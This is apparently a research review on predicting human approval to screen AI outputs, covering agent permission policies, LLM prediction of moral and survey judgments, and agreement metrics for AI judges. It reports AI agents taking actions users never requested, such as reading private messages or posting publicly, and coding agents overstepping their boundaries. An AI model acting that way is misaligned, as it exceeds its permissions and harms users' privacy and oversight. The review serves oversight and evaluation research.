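In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing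 private information.

The group with rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided every case. The group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. They were therefore still making most decisions in the moment, when people judge worst. The result might be different for experts writing rules about their own field. Some of the actions were also welcome even though nobody had asked for them.

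Expert criteria can be slow to apply, and they still require judgment. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators took a median of 4.73 minutes to score outputs against rubrics written by experts and 1.92 minutes to compare two outputs directly, and the comparisons were better at identifying the higher-quality output. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that principles such as "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" do not settle in advance how to trade one against the other in a borderline case, so the annotator has to decide.

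Overseers of a coding agent could sensibly use written rules for the few commands nobody should ever approve, and slow review of a sample of the rest. Hindsight is most useful when results arrive quickly and depend little on luck.

### Who decides what counts as considered

All these remedies face the objection that nobody ever fully observes considered approval. A person's verdict depends on the conditions under which they give it:

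P(approve | output, time, information, help)

In practice, a reviewer decides whether to approve the setup script in five seconds, from one line of text and without help. The reviewer might instead get 20 minutes, the full script and help from a colleague on the security team. But the reviewer could always learn more, so somebody has to choose where to stop.

That choice can affect the answer. The script may look acceptable to a reviewer who has been told that the security team trusts the download address, but not to one who has been told about a recent theft that began with a similar script. Both facts may be true and relevant. Even Anthropic's experiment depended on somebody deciding beforehand which commands were clearly dangerous.

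Reflection may also create the preference it is supposed to reveal. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) argues that values develop as people put them into words, so an annotation tool should help people work out the reasons for their choices. This seems right, but it means that the tool's design helps determine what people end up thinking. Longer reflection makes the problem worse, because what a developer would say after a year of thinking about privacy is much harder to predict than what they would say after an hour.

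The objection refutes the idea of a single true verdict, but it is a much weaker objection to using considered approval in practice. A company can give several groups of reviewers different briefings on the same case and compare their answers. Almost any reasonable briefing will lead people to refuse a script that steals passwords. If the verdict changes with the briefing, the screen should escalate the case rather than settle it automatically.

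### Whose approval to predict

Careful people also disagree with each other. In Yan's study, 34 people decided on each action individually. Of these, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it read private messages, and 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling.

In the case of the private messages, averaging gives a 35% chance of approval. Asking people the same question twice is one way to tell whether they are wavering or firmly split. If every participant answered at random, with a 35% chance of saying yes each time, the chance that one person gave the same answer twice would be 0.35² + 0.65², or about 55%. If 12 people firmly wanted the help and 22 firmly didn't, everyone would repeat their answer.

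Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should run checks of this kind before they combine anyone's ratings. Decades of survey research have found that people readily answer questions on which they have no real opinion, or make up a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were only random noise, removing those annotators should have shifted the averages much less.

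Two reviewers can each answer consistently and still be answering different questions. If one always reads "helpful" as "informative" and the other always reads it as "emotionally supportive", the remedy is to rewrite the question.

When people really disagree, a predictor can estimate the distribution of their verdicts instead of giving one number. Suppose a company has 4 security engineers and 16 product developers, and 1 of the engineers and 14 of the developers would approve a command. Overall approval is 15 out of 20, or 75%. A predictor that treated the groups separately would also show that three-quarters of the security engineers object.

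The company could then choose a jury, meaning the set of reviewers whose predicted verdicts count. If the two groups have equal weight, predicted approval is halfway between 25% and 87.5%, or about 56%. If only the security engineers count, it is 25%. The company can therefore allow or block the command based on the same predictions, depending on who is on the jury. Averaging all the labels is also a choice of jury, because it weights each group by its share of the labels, but no one has to defend that choice.

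Predicting distributions doesn't solve the problem of labels that don't reflect a real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues make this criticism of much of the work on representing diverse preferences, including reward models that predict a distribution or adapt to individuals. Such a model would reproduce careless answers as a minority view.

A predictor could also learn each person's standards separately. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, and differences between activities only 2.1%, so there may be a lot to learn. A personal predictor makes more sense for private messages, where the user bears most of the consequences, than for a shared customer database, where a predictor fitted to the most permissive developer would apply that developer's standards to everyone else's data.

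## How well language models predict human approval

A predictor needs many examples of a developer's decisions to learn that developer's standards, but general language models may already predict a good deal of what people approve of before anyone collects labels. In 2023, looking back at his report, Drexler wrote of his proposed models of approval, "This has happened". He suggested that an AI system that at least tries to serve people could consult a language model and conclude that it should not maximize paperclips or make people happy through forced brain surgery.

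Those are easy cases, and Drexler himself noted that most imagined AI disasters involve felonies. A useful screen also has to predict approval in cases where people hesitate, disagree or care about a detail.

### Why predicting text teaches a model about approval

Language models first learn to predict the next word in large amounts of text. For example, a text might say "When the tenants found out that the landlord had kept their deposit, they were furious". If the model gave "furious" a probability of 1%, its loss on that word is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, and if it gave 40%, the loss is about 0.9. Over millions of such sentences, a model can lower its loss by learning who objects to what, without anyone labeling the text.

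Strictly speaking, a language model learns how people write about approval, and people write more about scandals than about ordinary decency. Developers then train the model further to give answers they consider good, which may also change its predictions of what other people think.

A model can also know what people approve of without acting on it, just as a con artist can know what victims find acceptable and still cheat them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models justified their choices in moral dilemmas with more advanced principles than the choices reflected. This is a good reason not to trust an agent just because it talks sensibly about ethics. This gap is less of a problem for a screen, which needs only the predictor's estimate.

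### Moral judgments of short scenarios

The 2020 ETHICS dataset tests how well models predict people's moral judgments of short scenarios, and developers trained a specialized model, Delphi, on crowdsourced moral judgments. In 2023, the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that an ordinary language model, GPT-3.5, could do much the same without special training. Its ratings of 464 scenarios correlated with people's average ratings at r = 0.95, where 1 means the two sets of ratings rise together along a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

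The scenarios came from published psychology studies, so GPT-3.5 might have seen them in training. *How are those AI participants doing anyway* reports that when the researchers gave the model the beginning of a scenario, it did not continue with the original wording. This is only weak evidence that the model had not seen the scenarios, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

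Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tried a harder test by changing a few words in 30 of the scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. For example, a campaign to release "wrongfully convicted prisoners" became one to release "rightfully convicted prisoners". Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded set on a scale from −4 to 4. People's average rating of the prisoner campaign fell from 2.6 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from 3.86 to 3.81. Across four models, correlations with people's ratings ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 for the original scenarios but only from 0.46 to 0.64 for the reworded ones.

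Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, replied that many of the reworded scenarios hardly made sense, such as one about closing an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" could get in. They wrote 72 new scenarios that changed the meaning of old ones but stayed coherent, and had 727 Americans rate the old and new versions. Correlations with the human ratings were between 0.89 and 0.95 across four models for the new scenarios, and GPT-5 reached 0.97 over the whole set.

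They also reanalysed the scenarios from Schröder and colleagues. Models' errors were 1.08 points larger on the reworded versions than on the originals. After the researchers adjusted for how confusing people found the scenarios and how much they disagreed, the gap shrank to 0.44 points and was no longer statistically significant. But with only 30 pairs of scenarios, a gap of that size could easily be real. People may also disagree about a scenario because it is hard rather than badly written.

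On ordinary, coherent sentences, Dillion and colleagues seem to have the stronger case. The prisoner example is still worrying because it is coherent and depends on one word. One word may also determine whether a proposed change to a training pipeline turns a privacy filter on or off.

Models' ratings can also correlate highly with people's and still contain substantial errors. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which two older OpenAI models and 940 people rated 60 situations. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the situations. The models rated good actions as better than people did and bad actions as worse. One model used only nine different scores, while people's average ratings took 57 different values.

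Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 1.00, so it was typically off by about a point on the nine-point scale. Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller model, was typically off by about three-quarters of a point. Errors of this kind are more harmful when a model is used for screening than when it is used for ranking.

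Some of the errors are systematic. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models ranked moral violations in much the same order as people. On average, though, the models rated disloyalty, disrespect for authority and violations of sanctity less severely than people did, and violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely. A screen built on such a model would tend to miss objections of the first kind and raise false alarms about the second.

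### Survey answers

People disagree much more about the attitudes measured in surveys than about acts such as shaking a baby. Dillion and colleagues also had models predict answers to 36 questions about family and gender roles from a 2022 survey in 32 countries. The full dataset came out after the models' training had ended. GPT-4.1's predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with the average answer to each question in each country, and Llama 3.3's had a correlation of 0.50. These correlations are high enough to be useful but much lower than those for moral scenarios. GPT-4.1's errors were smallest for the United States and largest for Japan.

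The same study suggests building approval predictors by asking a model directly what share of people would choose each answer. Researchers have often instead asked a model the same question hundreds of times and treated its answers as a simulated population, but this method produced the worst match to the real spread of opinion in the survey data.

The most recent results are better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures how far predicted shares are from real ones using total variation distance:

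TVD = ½ · (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the predicted shares of people giving each answer, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the real shares. If a model predicts a split of 50%, 30% and 20% and the real split is 56%, 28% and 16%, the distance is half the sum of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.04, which is 0.06. This means 6% of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real split. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each had a distance of about 0.06 on European opinion surveys after seeing a few examples, and a smaller distance on a set of new questions.

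The models were worse at predicting how groups differ. Opus 5 got the direction of the difference right 82.9% of the time, and the newer Opus 5.5 did so 80.9% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, and a statistical model based on demographics got 76.8%. The study's own smaller system had a distance of 0.045 on questions held back from its training. Using only the national figure gave 0.056, so a large part of the accuracy came from matching national opinion.

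### Results of social experiments

An AI design service would need to predict both what people think of a design and how changing it would alter their reactions. Social experiments test the second kind of prediction. Researchers show different versions of a text to randomly chosen groups and measure the effect as the difference between the groups' average answers.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a study in *Nature*, covers 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate people's answers to each version of an experiment, then subtracted one average from the other to predict the effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, about as strongly as pooled human forecasts did. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using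 Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85.

The correlations between GPT-4's predictions and the actual results remained high for experiments that had not been published or posted online before its training cutoff, so memorization cannot explain those correlations. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. Its correlations were also lower in a second set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those for experts' predictions.

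Models also seem to have trouble predicting how factors combine. According to *The AI interviewer*, a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Approval often depends on such interactions. For example, people may be happy for an agent to delete old files and to work overnight without asking, but object strongly if it deletes files overnight without asking.

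A model can also give realistic answers and still get treatment effects wrong. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found this in three datasets on climate attitudes and behaviour, though only with lightweight models.

Language models predict people's responses better after training on real ones. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. On new studies, their best model's predictions were 26% closer to the real distributions of responses than those of the model they started from. When the training included some conditions of a study, predictions for its other conditions improved by 71%. This suggests that a company building a screen might gain more from a modest number of labels from its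 own development process than from a huge collection from elsewhere.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, the best-known model of this kind. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 adapted with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. For people left out of the training data, the adaptation reduced the average log loss per choice from 0.58 to 0.44, so the typical probability the model gave to a person's actual choice rose from about 56% to 64%. Centaur also beat specialized psychological models in all but one experiment.

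Most of these choices came from laboratory tasks such as gambling games, and Centaur was given the person's earlier choices in the same task. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also did well on a moral decision-making experiment that was not in its training data. But on the reworded moral scenarios from Schröder and colleagues, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.61, no better than the 0.64 of the Llama model it was built from.

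### Particular individuals

The best-known positive result on individuals comes from interviews. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) presents simulations of about 1,000 Americans, based on two-hour interviews with each of them. Models of this kind are often called digital twins. The researchers divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency over two weeks:

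normalized accuracy = share of answers the twin got right / share the person repeated

If a twin gets 68% of a person's answers right and the person repeats their own answers 80% of the time, the twin's normalized accuracy is 85%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a normalized accuracy of 83% for the interview twins, or 86% with survey data added. Basic demographic facts alone gave 74%, so most of the score did not depend on the interviews.

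Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. 1,784 people took part. The main model was GPT-4.1, but other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

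| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, expressed as a share of the scale, so even random answers score well. The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond demographics. They did help the model tell people apart, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.20.

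The two studies measure different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to. The interview study's main correlations compare a person's answers with the twin's across many questions. A twin can score well on that measure by reproducing preferences that nearly everyone shares. Peng and colleagues tested, one question at a time, whether the twins could predict which people would give higher answers. A company that wants to know which of its reviewers would object to a change needs the second kind of prediction.

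Peng and colleagues also found signs that familiar tests overstate the models' accuracy. People tend to stick with whichever option is preselected, and the twins showed this effect strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a new one. The twins were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts, and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. If that tendency extends to AI development, a screen would underestimate people's objections to the technology it is supposed to check.

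Language models also predict individuals weakly outside surveys. Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, gave 27 models descriptions of 1,511 Serbian adults and had them predict each person's reactions to 56 social media posts. On likes and dislikes, the models scored 0.29 on a measure where any strategy that ignores the input scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. A simple text classifier trained on the reactions scored 0.36. Raw accuracy would have been misleading here, as it is with permission prompts.

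*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for personality questionnaires. Many models had low average error because their predictions stayed close to typical scores, not because they captured the individual.

### How a model can predict the average and miss the person

Suppose two security engineers and two developers rate three proposed changes from 0 to 10, and a screen passes anything above 5.5.

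| Change | Engineer 1 | Engineer 2 | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Average | Prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The model's predictions match the averages exactly, so the correlation between the two is 1. On change B, however, the model is off by two points for the typical person and predicts a rejection when both developers would approve. It also can't identify who would approve, because it gives everyone the same score.

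Average ratings are easier to predict than individual ones, partly because averaging reduces noise. If each person's rating varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the noise in the average of 100 people's ratings is 2/√100, or 0.2 points. A single person's rating still has the full 2 points of noise, so researchers compare the accuracy of models of individuals with how consistently people repeat their own ratings.

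The prediction for change B also has no spread, while the real ratings range from 2 to 8. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the digital twins' answers did vary, but less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A screen whose predictions vary too little would underestimate how many people are strongly opposed, even if it got the average right.

Now suppose developers wrote three-quarters of the text the model learned from. If the model gives their opinions three-quarters of the weight, its predictions become 8.5, 6 and 2.5. These still correlate with the true averages at above 0.99, but change B passes the screen. A similar skew may occur with whole populations. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that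 some models' judgments had near-zero or negative correlations with moral views in some countries.

Weak prediction of individuals matters most for a predictor meant to learn one user's preferences. A company that screens changes to a shared product often needs only the average verdict of a suitable group, provided the model can predict when the group is split. There is some evidence that models can do this. Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between GPT-5's estimates of how much people would disagree about a scenario and how much they actually disagreed. But GPT-5's confidence in its own rating was essentially unrelated to the size of its error.

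### From everyday scenarios to training pipelines

Drexler was largely right about everyday conduct. Language models predict well what most people, or at least most Americans, think of lying, stealing and helping a neighbour. However, Drexler mainly meant such models to guide AI services, including those that develop other AI systems, and this research is only indirect evidence about that use.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They found that the evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgments of curated scenarios. The writer of such a scenario has already picked out the relevant facts and stated them in a sentence or two. For example, "Person X copied a classmate's answer sheet on a makeup final exam" contains almost all the information needed to judge the act.

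A pipeline change does not come in that form. In the earlier example with the unfiltered support chats, the model would have to infer from the code that the change exposes people's addresses before it could apply what it has learned about privacy.

Other design decisions, such as whether one model should grade another model's training data, have no everyday equivalent. Few people outside the field have expressed an opinion on them, and much of the writing about them comes from the people who build the systems. Good results on moral scenarios are therefore weak evidence that a model could predict approval of these decisions.

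## Measuring agreement between a predictor and human reviewers

General tests provide little information for development decisions, so a company that wants to screen its own outputs has to test the predictor on those outputs. The usual method is to have people judge a sample and count how often the predictor gives the same verdict, but a useless predictor can score very well on this measure.

### One batch, several measures

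Suppose an automated process produces 10,000 outputs, and careful reviewers reject 100 of them. The predictor flags 90 of those 100 and 198 of the other 9,900.

| | Reviewers reject | Reviewers approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor flags | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Predictor passes | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the predictor and the reviewers give the same verdict. Here it is (90 + 9,702) / 10,000, or 97.9%. A model that approves everything scores higher, at 99%, because it agrees with the reviewers on all 9,900 good outputs.

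Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given each judge's rejection rate. The predictor flags 2.88% of the outputs and the reviewers reject 1%. If both rejected outputs at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.0288 × 0.01 + 0.9712 × 0.99, or about 96.2%, of the outputs. Kappa is therefore (0.9792 − 0.9618) / (1 − 0.9618), or about 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the model that approves everything, P_o and P_e are both 0.99, so kappa is 0.

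Kappa ranks the two models correctly, but its value depends on how common bad outputs are. If half the outputs were bad and the predictor made errors at the same rates as before, its kappa would be 0.88. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* reports a real case where two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%) when assessing animals for breeding. Almost all the shared verdicts were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. If the 53 agreements had been split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa would have been 0.77.

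*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares language-model judges with human annotators on whether coding agents overstepped their boundaries. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for violations that involved reading files, but −0.01 for those that involved changing the system environment. Violations of the second kind were so rare in some tasks that a few disagreements sharply lowered kappa despite high raw agreement. A kappa near zero may therefore mean that the judge is bad, or only that the sample contained too few violations to tell.

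Some alternatives to kappa don't collapse in this way. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that one of them, Gwet's AC1, stays close to observed agreement even when one verdict is very common. This is a drawback for a screen, because AC1 is about 0.98 for the predictor and 0.99 for the model that approves everything, so the useless model again scores higher.

Reporting the two kinds of error separately is more informative. The miss rate is the share of bad outputs that the predictor passes, here 10 / 100, or 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it flags, here 198 / 9,900, or 2%. The model that approves everything has a miss rate of 100%. Neither rate changes when bad outputs become rarer, as long as the kinds of bad output stay the same.

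*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends comparing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on good and bad outputs. The predictor catches 90% of bad outputs and passes 98% of good ones, so its balanced accuracy is 94%, while the model that approves everything gets 50%. *OSReward* (2026) uses the same measure for 27 judges of computer-use agents and also reports the two success rates separately.

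Any single score involves a choice about how to weigh misses against false alarms. Balanced accuracy gives the two rates equal weight, so missing one bad output in this batch counts as much as wrongly flagging 99 good ones. That might be sensible for typos but not for leaks of customer data. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found that judges with similar overall scores differed substantially in their rates of both errors. A company choosing a screen therefore needs both rates, measured at the cut-off it will use.

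### Calibration

A predictor that outputs probabilities can also be well or badly calibrated. It is well calibrated if people approve about 70% of the outputs it gives a 70% chance of approval, about 90% of those it gives a 90% chance, and so on.

Suppose the predictor in the example gives only two probabilities of approval, one for the outputs it passes and one for those it flags. Reviewers approve 9,702 of the 9,712 passed outputs and 198 of the 288 flagged ones, so a well-calibrated predictor would give the first group 99.9% and the second 69%. Both probabilities are above 50%, so a cut-off at 50% would block nothing. When bad outputs are rare, a useful screen has to block many outputs that are probably fine.

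Good calibration isn't enough on its own. If reviewers approve 99% of a batch, a model that gives every output a 99% chance of approval is perfectly calibrated on that batch, but its predictions don't distinguish the outputs reviewers approve from the ones they reject.

Language models that rate one output at a time are often poorly calibrated and bad at telling better outputs from worse ones. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that their ratings were poorly calibrated and varied when they rated the same response again. The judges also often gave a preferred response and a rejected one the same rating. A company can correct poor calibration by comparing past ratings with people's verdicts, but this correction cannot separate two outputs with identical ratings.

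### Finding rare misses

In practice, people review only the 288 flagged outputs, not all 10,000. They can count the false alarms among these, but they never see the 10 bad outputs that passed. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on AI judges, has this limitation because, to save effort, annotators saw only agent runs in which a judge had flagged at least one error. The data are therefore more informative about false alarms than about misses.

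The remedy is a random audit of the passed outputs, but the numbers are discouraging. About 0.1% of the passed outputs are bad (10 / 9,712). If the process keeps producing outputs at this rate, the chance that n random audits find no bad output is

(1 − 0.00103)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when n is about 2,900, so a company needs about 2,900 audits for a 95% chance of finding even one miss. At five minutes each, they take about 240 hours. If the company cares only about this one batch, about 2,500 audits are enough, because each audit that finds no miss leaves the 10 misses among fewer remaining outputs. Estimating the miss rate with any precision, or noticing that it has changed, takes many more audits.

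Small audits can be falsely reassuring. An audit of 200 passed outputs would find nothing wrong about 81% of the time with this predictor, and 13% of the time even with a model that approved everything.

As a rule of thumb, if n random cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a Claude judge on 292 labelled attempts to combine conflicting code changes. The judge passed no bad attempts but rejected about 35% of the acceptable ones. The reported figures imply that about 111 attempts were bad, so the true miss rate could still be almost 3%. A separate blind sample of 40 cases included 20 false conflicts, in which the changes did not really clash. On those 20, a judge assessing whether attempts were valid in their own right passed two of the four bad ones. Four cases are too few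 to estimate a rate, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a judge with no observed misses will catch every bad attempt.

Planting known bad outputs takes much less work than random audits. Anthropic did this with dangerous commands in its experiment on approval fatigue. With 100 planted outputs, a company can estimate the miss rate to within several percentage points. The estimate applies only to the kinds of bad output that somebody thought to plant, so planting can supplement random audits but can't replace them.

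Once a company knows both error rates, it can estimate how many outputs are bad from the number flagged. *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends a correction of this kind, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

share bad = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.02), or 1%, which is correct. But if the company had measured the false alarm rate as 2.5% instead of 2%, the estimate would be about 0.4%. When bad outputs are rare, most flags are false alarms, so a small error in the false alarm rate greatly distorts the estimate.

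### The human ceiling

Reviewers disagree with each other, although the example has so far treated their verdicts as correct. If the 100 rejections are the majority verdicts of a panel, another careful person would not match them perfectly either. A sensible comparison for the predictor is therefore how well one reviewer predicts the others, often called the human ceiling.

Suppose an additional reviewer rejects 60 of the 100 bad outputs and 40 of the good ones.

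| | Agreement | Kappa | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 97.9% | 0.46 | 10% | 2% |
| Additional reviewer | 99.2% | 0.60 | 40% | 0.4% |
| Model that approves everything | 99.0% | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The reviewer has higher agreement and a higher kappa than the predictor but misses four times as many bad outputs. If misses are serious and a false alarm takes only a few minutes of someone's time, the predictor is the better screen.

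A predictor can also agree with reviewers more often than they agree with each other without that meaning much. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a language model agreed with human experts on 95.7% of annotations, while the experts agreed with each other on 92.6%. But the experts' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.067, because nearly all the verdicts were "correct". Figures like these don't establish that either the model or the experts could spot an error.

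Clearer instructions can also raise the level of agreement among human reviewers, which is the ceiling for a predictor. After *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) improved its instructions to annotators, the rate of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%. Before concluding that a predictor is as good as people, a company should check that it has told people clearly what to judge.

### Tests for replacing a reviewer

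Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with human reviewers into a formal test. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks who matches the remaining people better on each item, the model or the person left out. The model beats that person if

ρ_model > ρ_person − ε

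by a statistically significant margin. Here ρ_model is the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and ρ_person is the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model. If ρ_model is 80% and ρ_person is 90%, the model can win with an allowance of 0.2 but not with one of 0.05. A model that beats at least half the people passes the test.

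At least one language model passed on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried. But they set ε at 0.2 for experts, which lets a model pass even if it does noticeably worse than an expert.

The basic test also works poorly for predictors used as screens. If people reject 1% of outputs, a model that approves everything ties with every reviewer on nearly all items, so it passes easily. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for imbalanced labels like these.

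*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test that handles the problem better. It repeatedly draws a panel of three human verdicts for each item, replaces one with the model's verdict, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. The agreement statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance as kappa does. By default, the model passes if it is statistically clear that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. If the panel members agree with each other as well as the additional reviewer in the example agrees with the majority, alpha starts at about 0.60. Replacing one of them with a model that approves everything would cut alpha to about 0.30, a clear failure. Omar and colleagues found that 100 items are often enough, but they would not be enough here, because 100 random outputs contain only one bad output on average.

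The newer test also works when different people judge different items, as reviewers at a company usually do. The 18 models that Omar and colleagues tested passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each combination. The results depended heavily on the task. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.38 to 0.45 on Scruples, a set of moral judgments about everyday situations, but lowered it from 0.20 to 0.14 on DICES-350, which covers the safety of chatbot conversations. This fits the earlier evidence that models are good at predicting approval of everyday conduct and less reliable elsewhere.

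Passing the test means little if people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was lower than that in most of their datasets that record which of two AI outputs people prefer.

### Items with no single right answer

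Agreement can be low because reviewers find more than one decision acceptable, not just because they are careless. Suppose every reviewer thinks that a proposed change to a training pipeline could reasonably either pass or go to a privacy officer. If they have to pick one answer, 70% might choose "pass". A predictor that passes the change then agrees with 70% of them, and one that escalates it agrees with 30%, though all the reviewers would accept either decision.

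Recording only one rating from each reviewer when several could be correct can lead a company to choose the wrong predictor. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct ratings. A simple remedy is to ask reviewers to mark every verdict they would accept, and to count the predictor as wrong only if its verdict is not among them.

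More careful labelling does not remove the problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined human and AI labelling to build a family of leading reward models, but still concluded that some preferences are inherently ill-defined or not shared by everyone.

### What benchmarks find

Public benchmarks compare many predictors on the same items. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The six categories are factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. The ties category checks that a model doesn't strongly prefer one correct answer over another, such as "red" over "green" as a colour of the rainbow.

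The best model in 2025, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as answering without the letter "u". An ordinary program can easily check such instructions instead.

Newer results look higher partly because the test is easier. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) split the same benchmark into pairs of answers, where guessing scores 50%. Leading general models scored 90% to 93% on these pairs. A model that gets each pair right 94% of the time, independently, would pick the best of four answers only about 83% of the time (0.94³).

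Reward models have also improved. RM-Bench tests whether they prefer a correct answer to a subtly wrong one, and in its hard cases the wrong answer has the more impressive style. According to figures in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), several older reward models scored between 42% and 50% on these cases, no better than guessing. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 93.5%.

Scores are much lower when the right answer is defined as the one people preferred. The leading models that Lai and colleagues tested matched people's choices only 63% to 70% of the time on the PPE-Preference dataset. This is partly because people disagree with each other. On MT-Bench, another set of comparisons between AI answers, Calderon and colleagues found that pairs of experts agreed only 66% of the time.

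Disagreement among humans explains only part of the gap between predictors and reviewers. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), five recent models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched human preferences on MT-Bench 63% to 73% of the time. A reweighting method meant to steer the model judges' subjective preferences raised this to 80% or 81%. The models had apparently been applying different standards from the people, which developers can partly correct.

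### Whether benchmark scores predict usefulness

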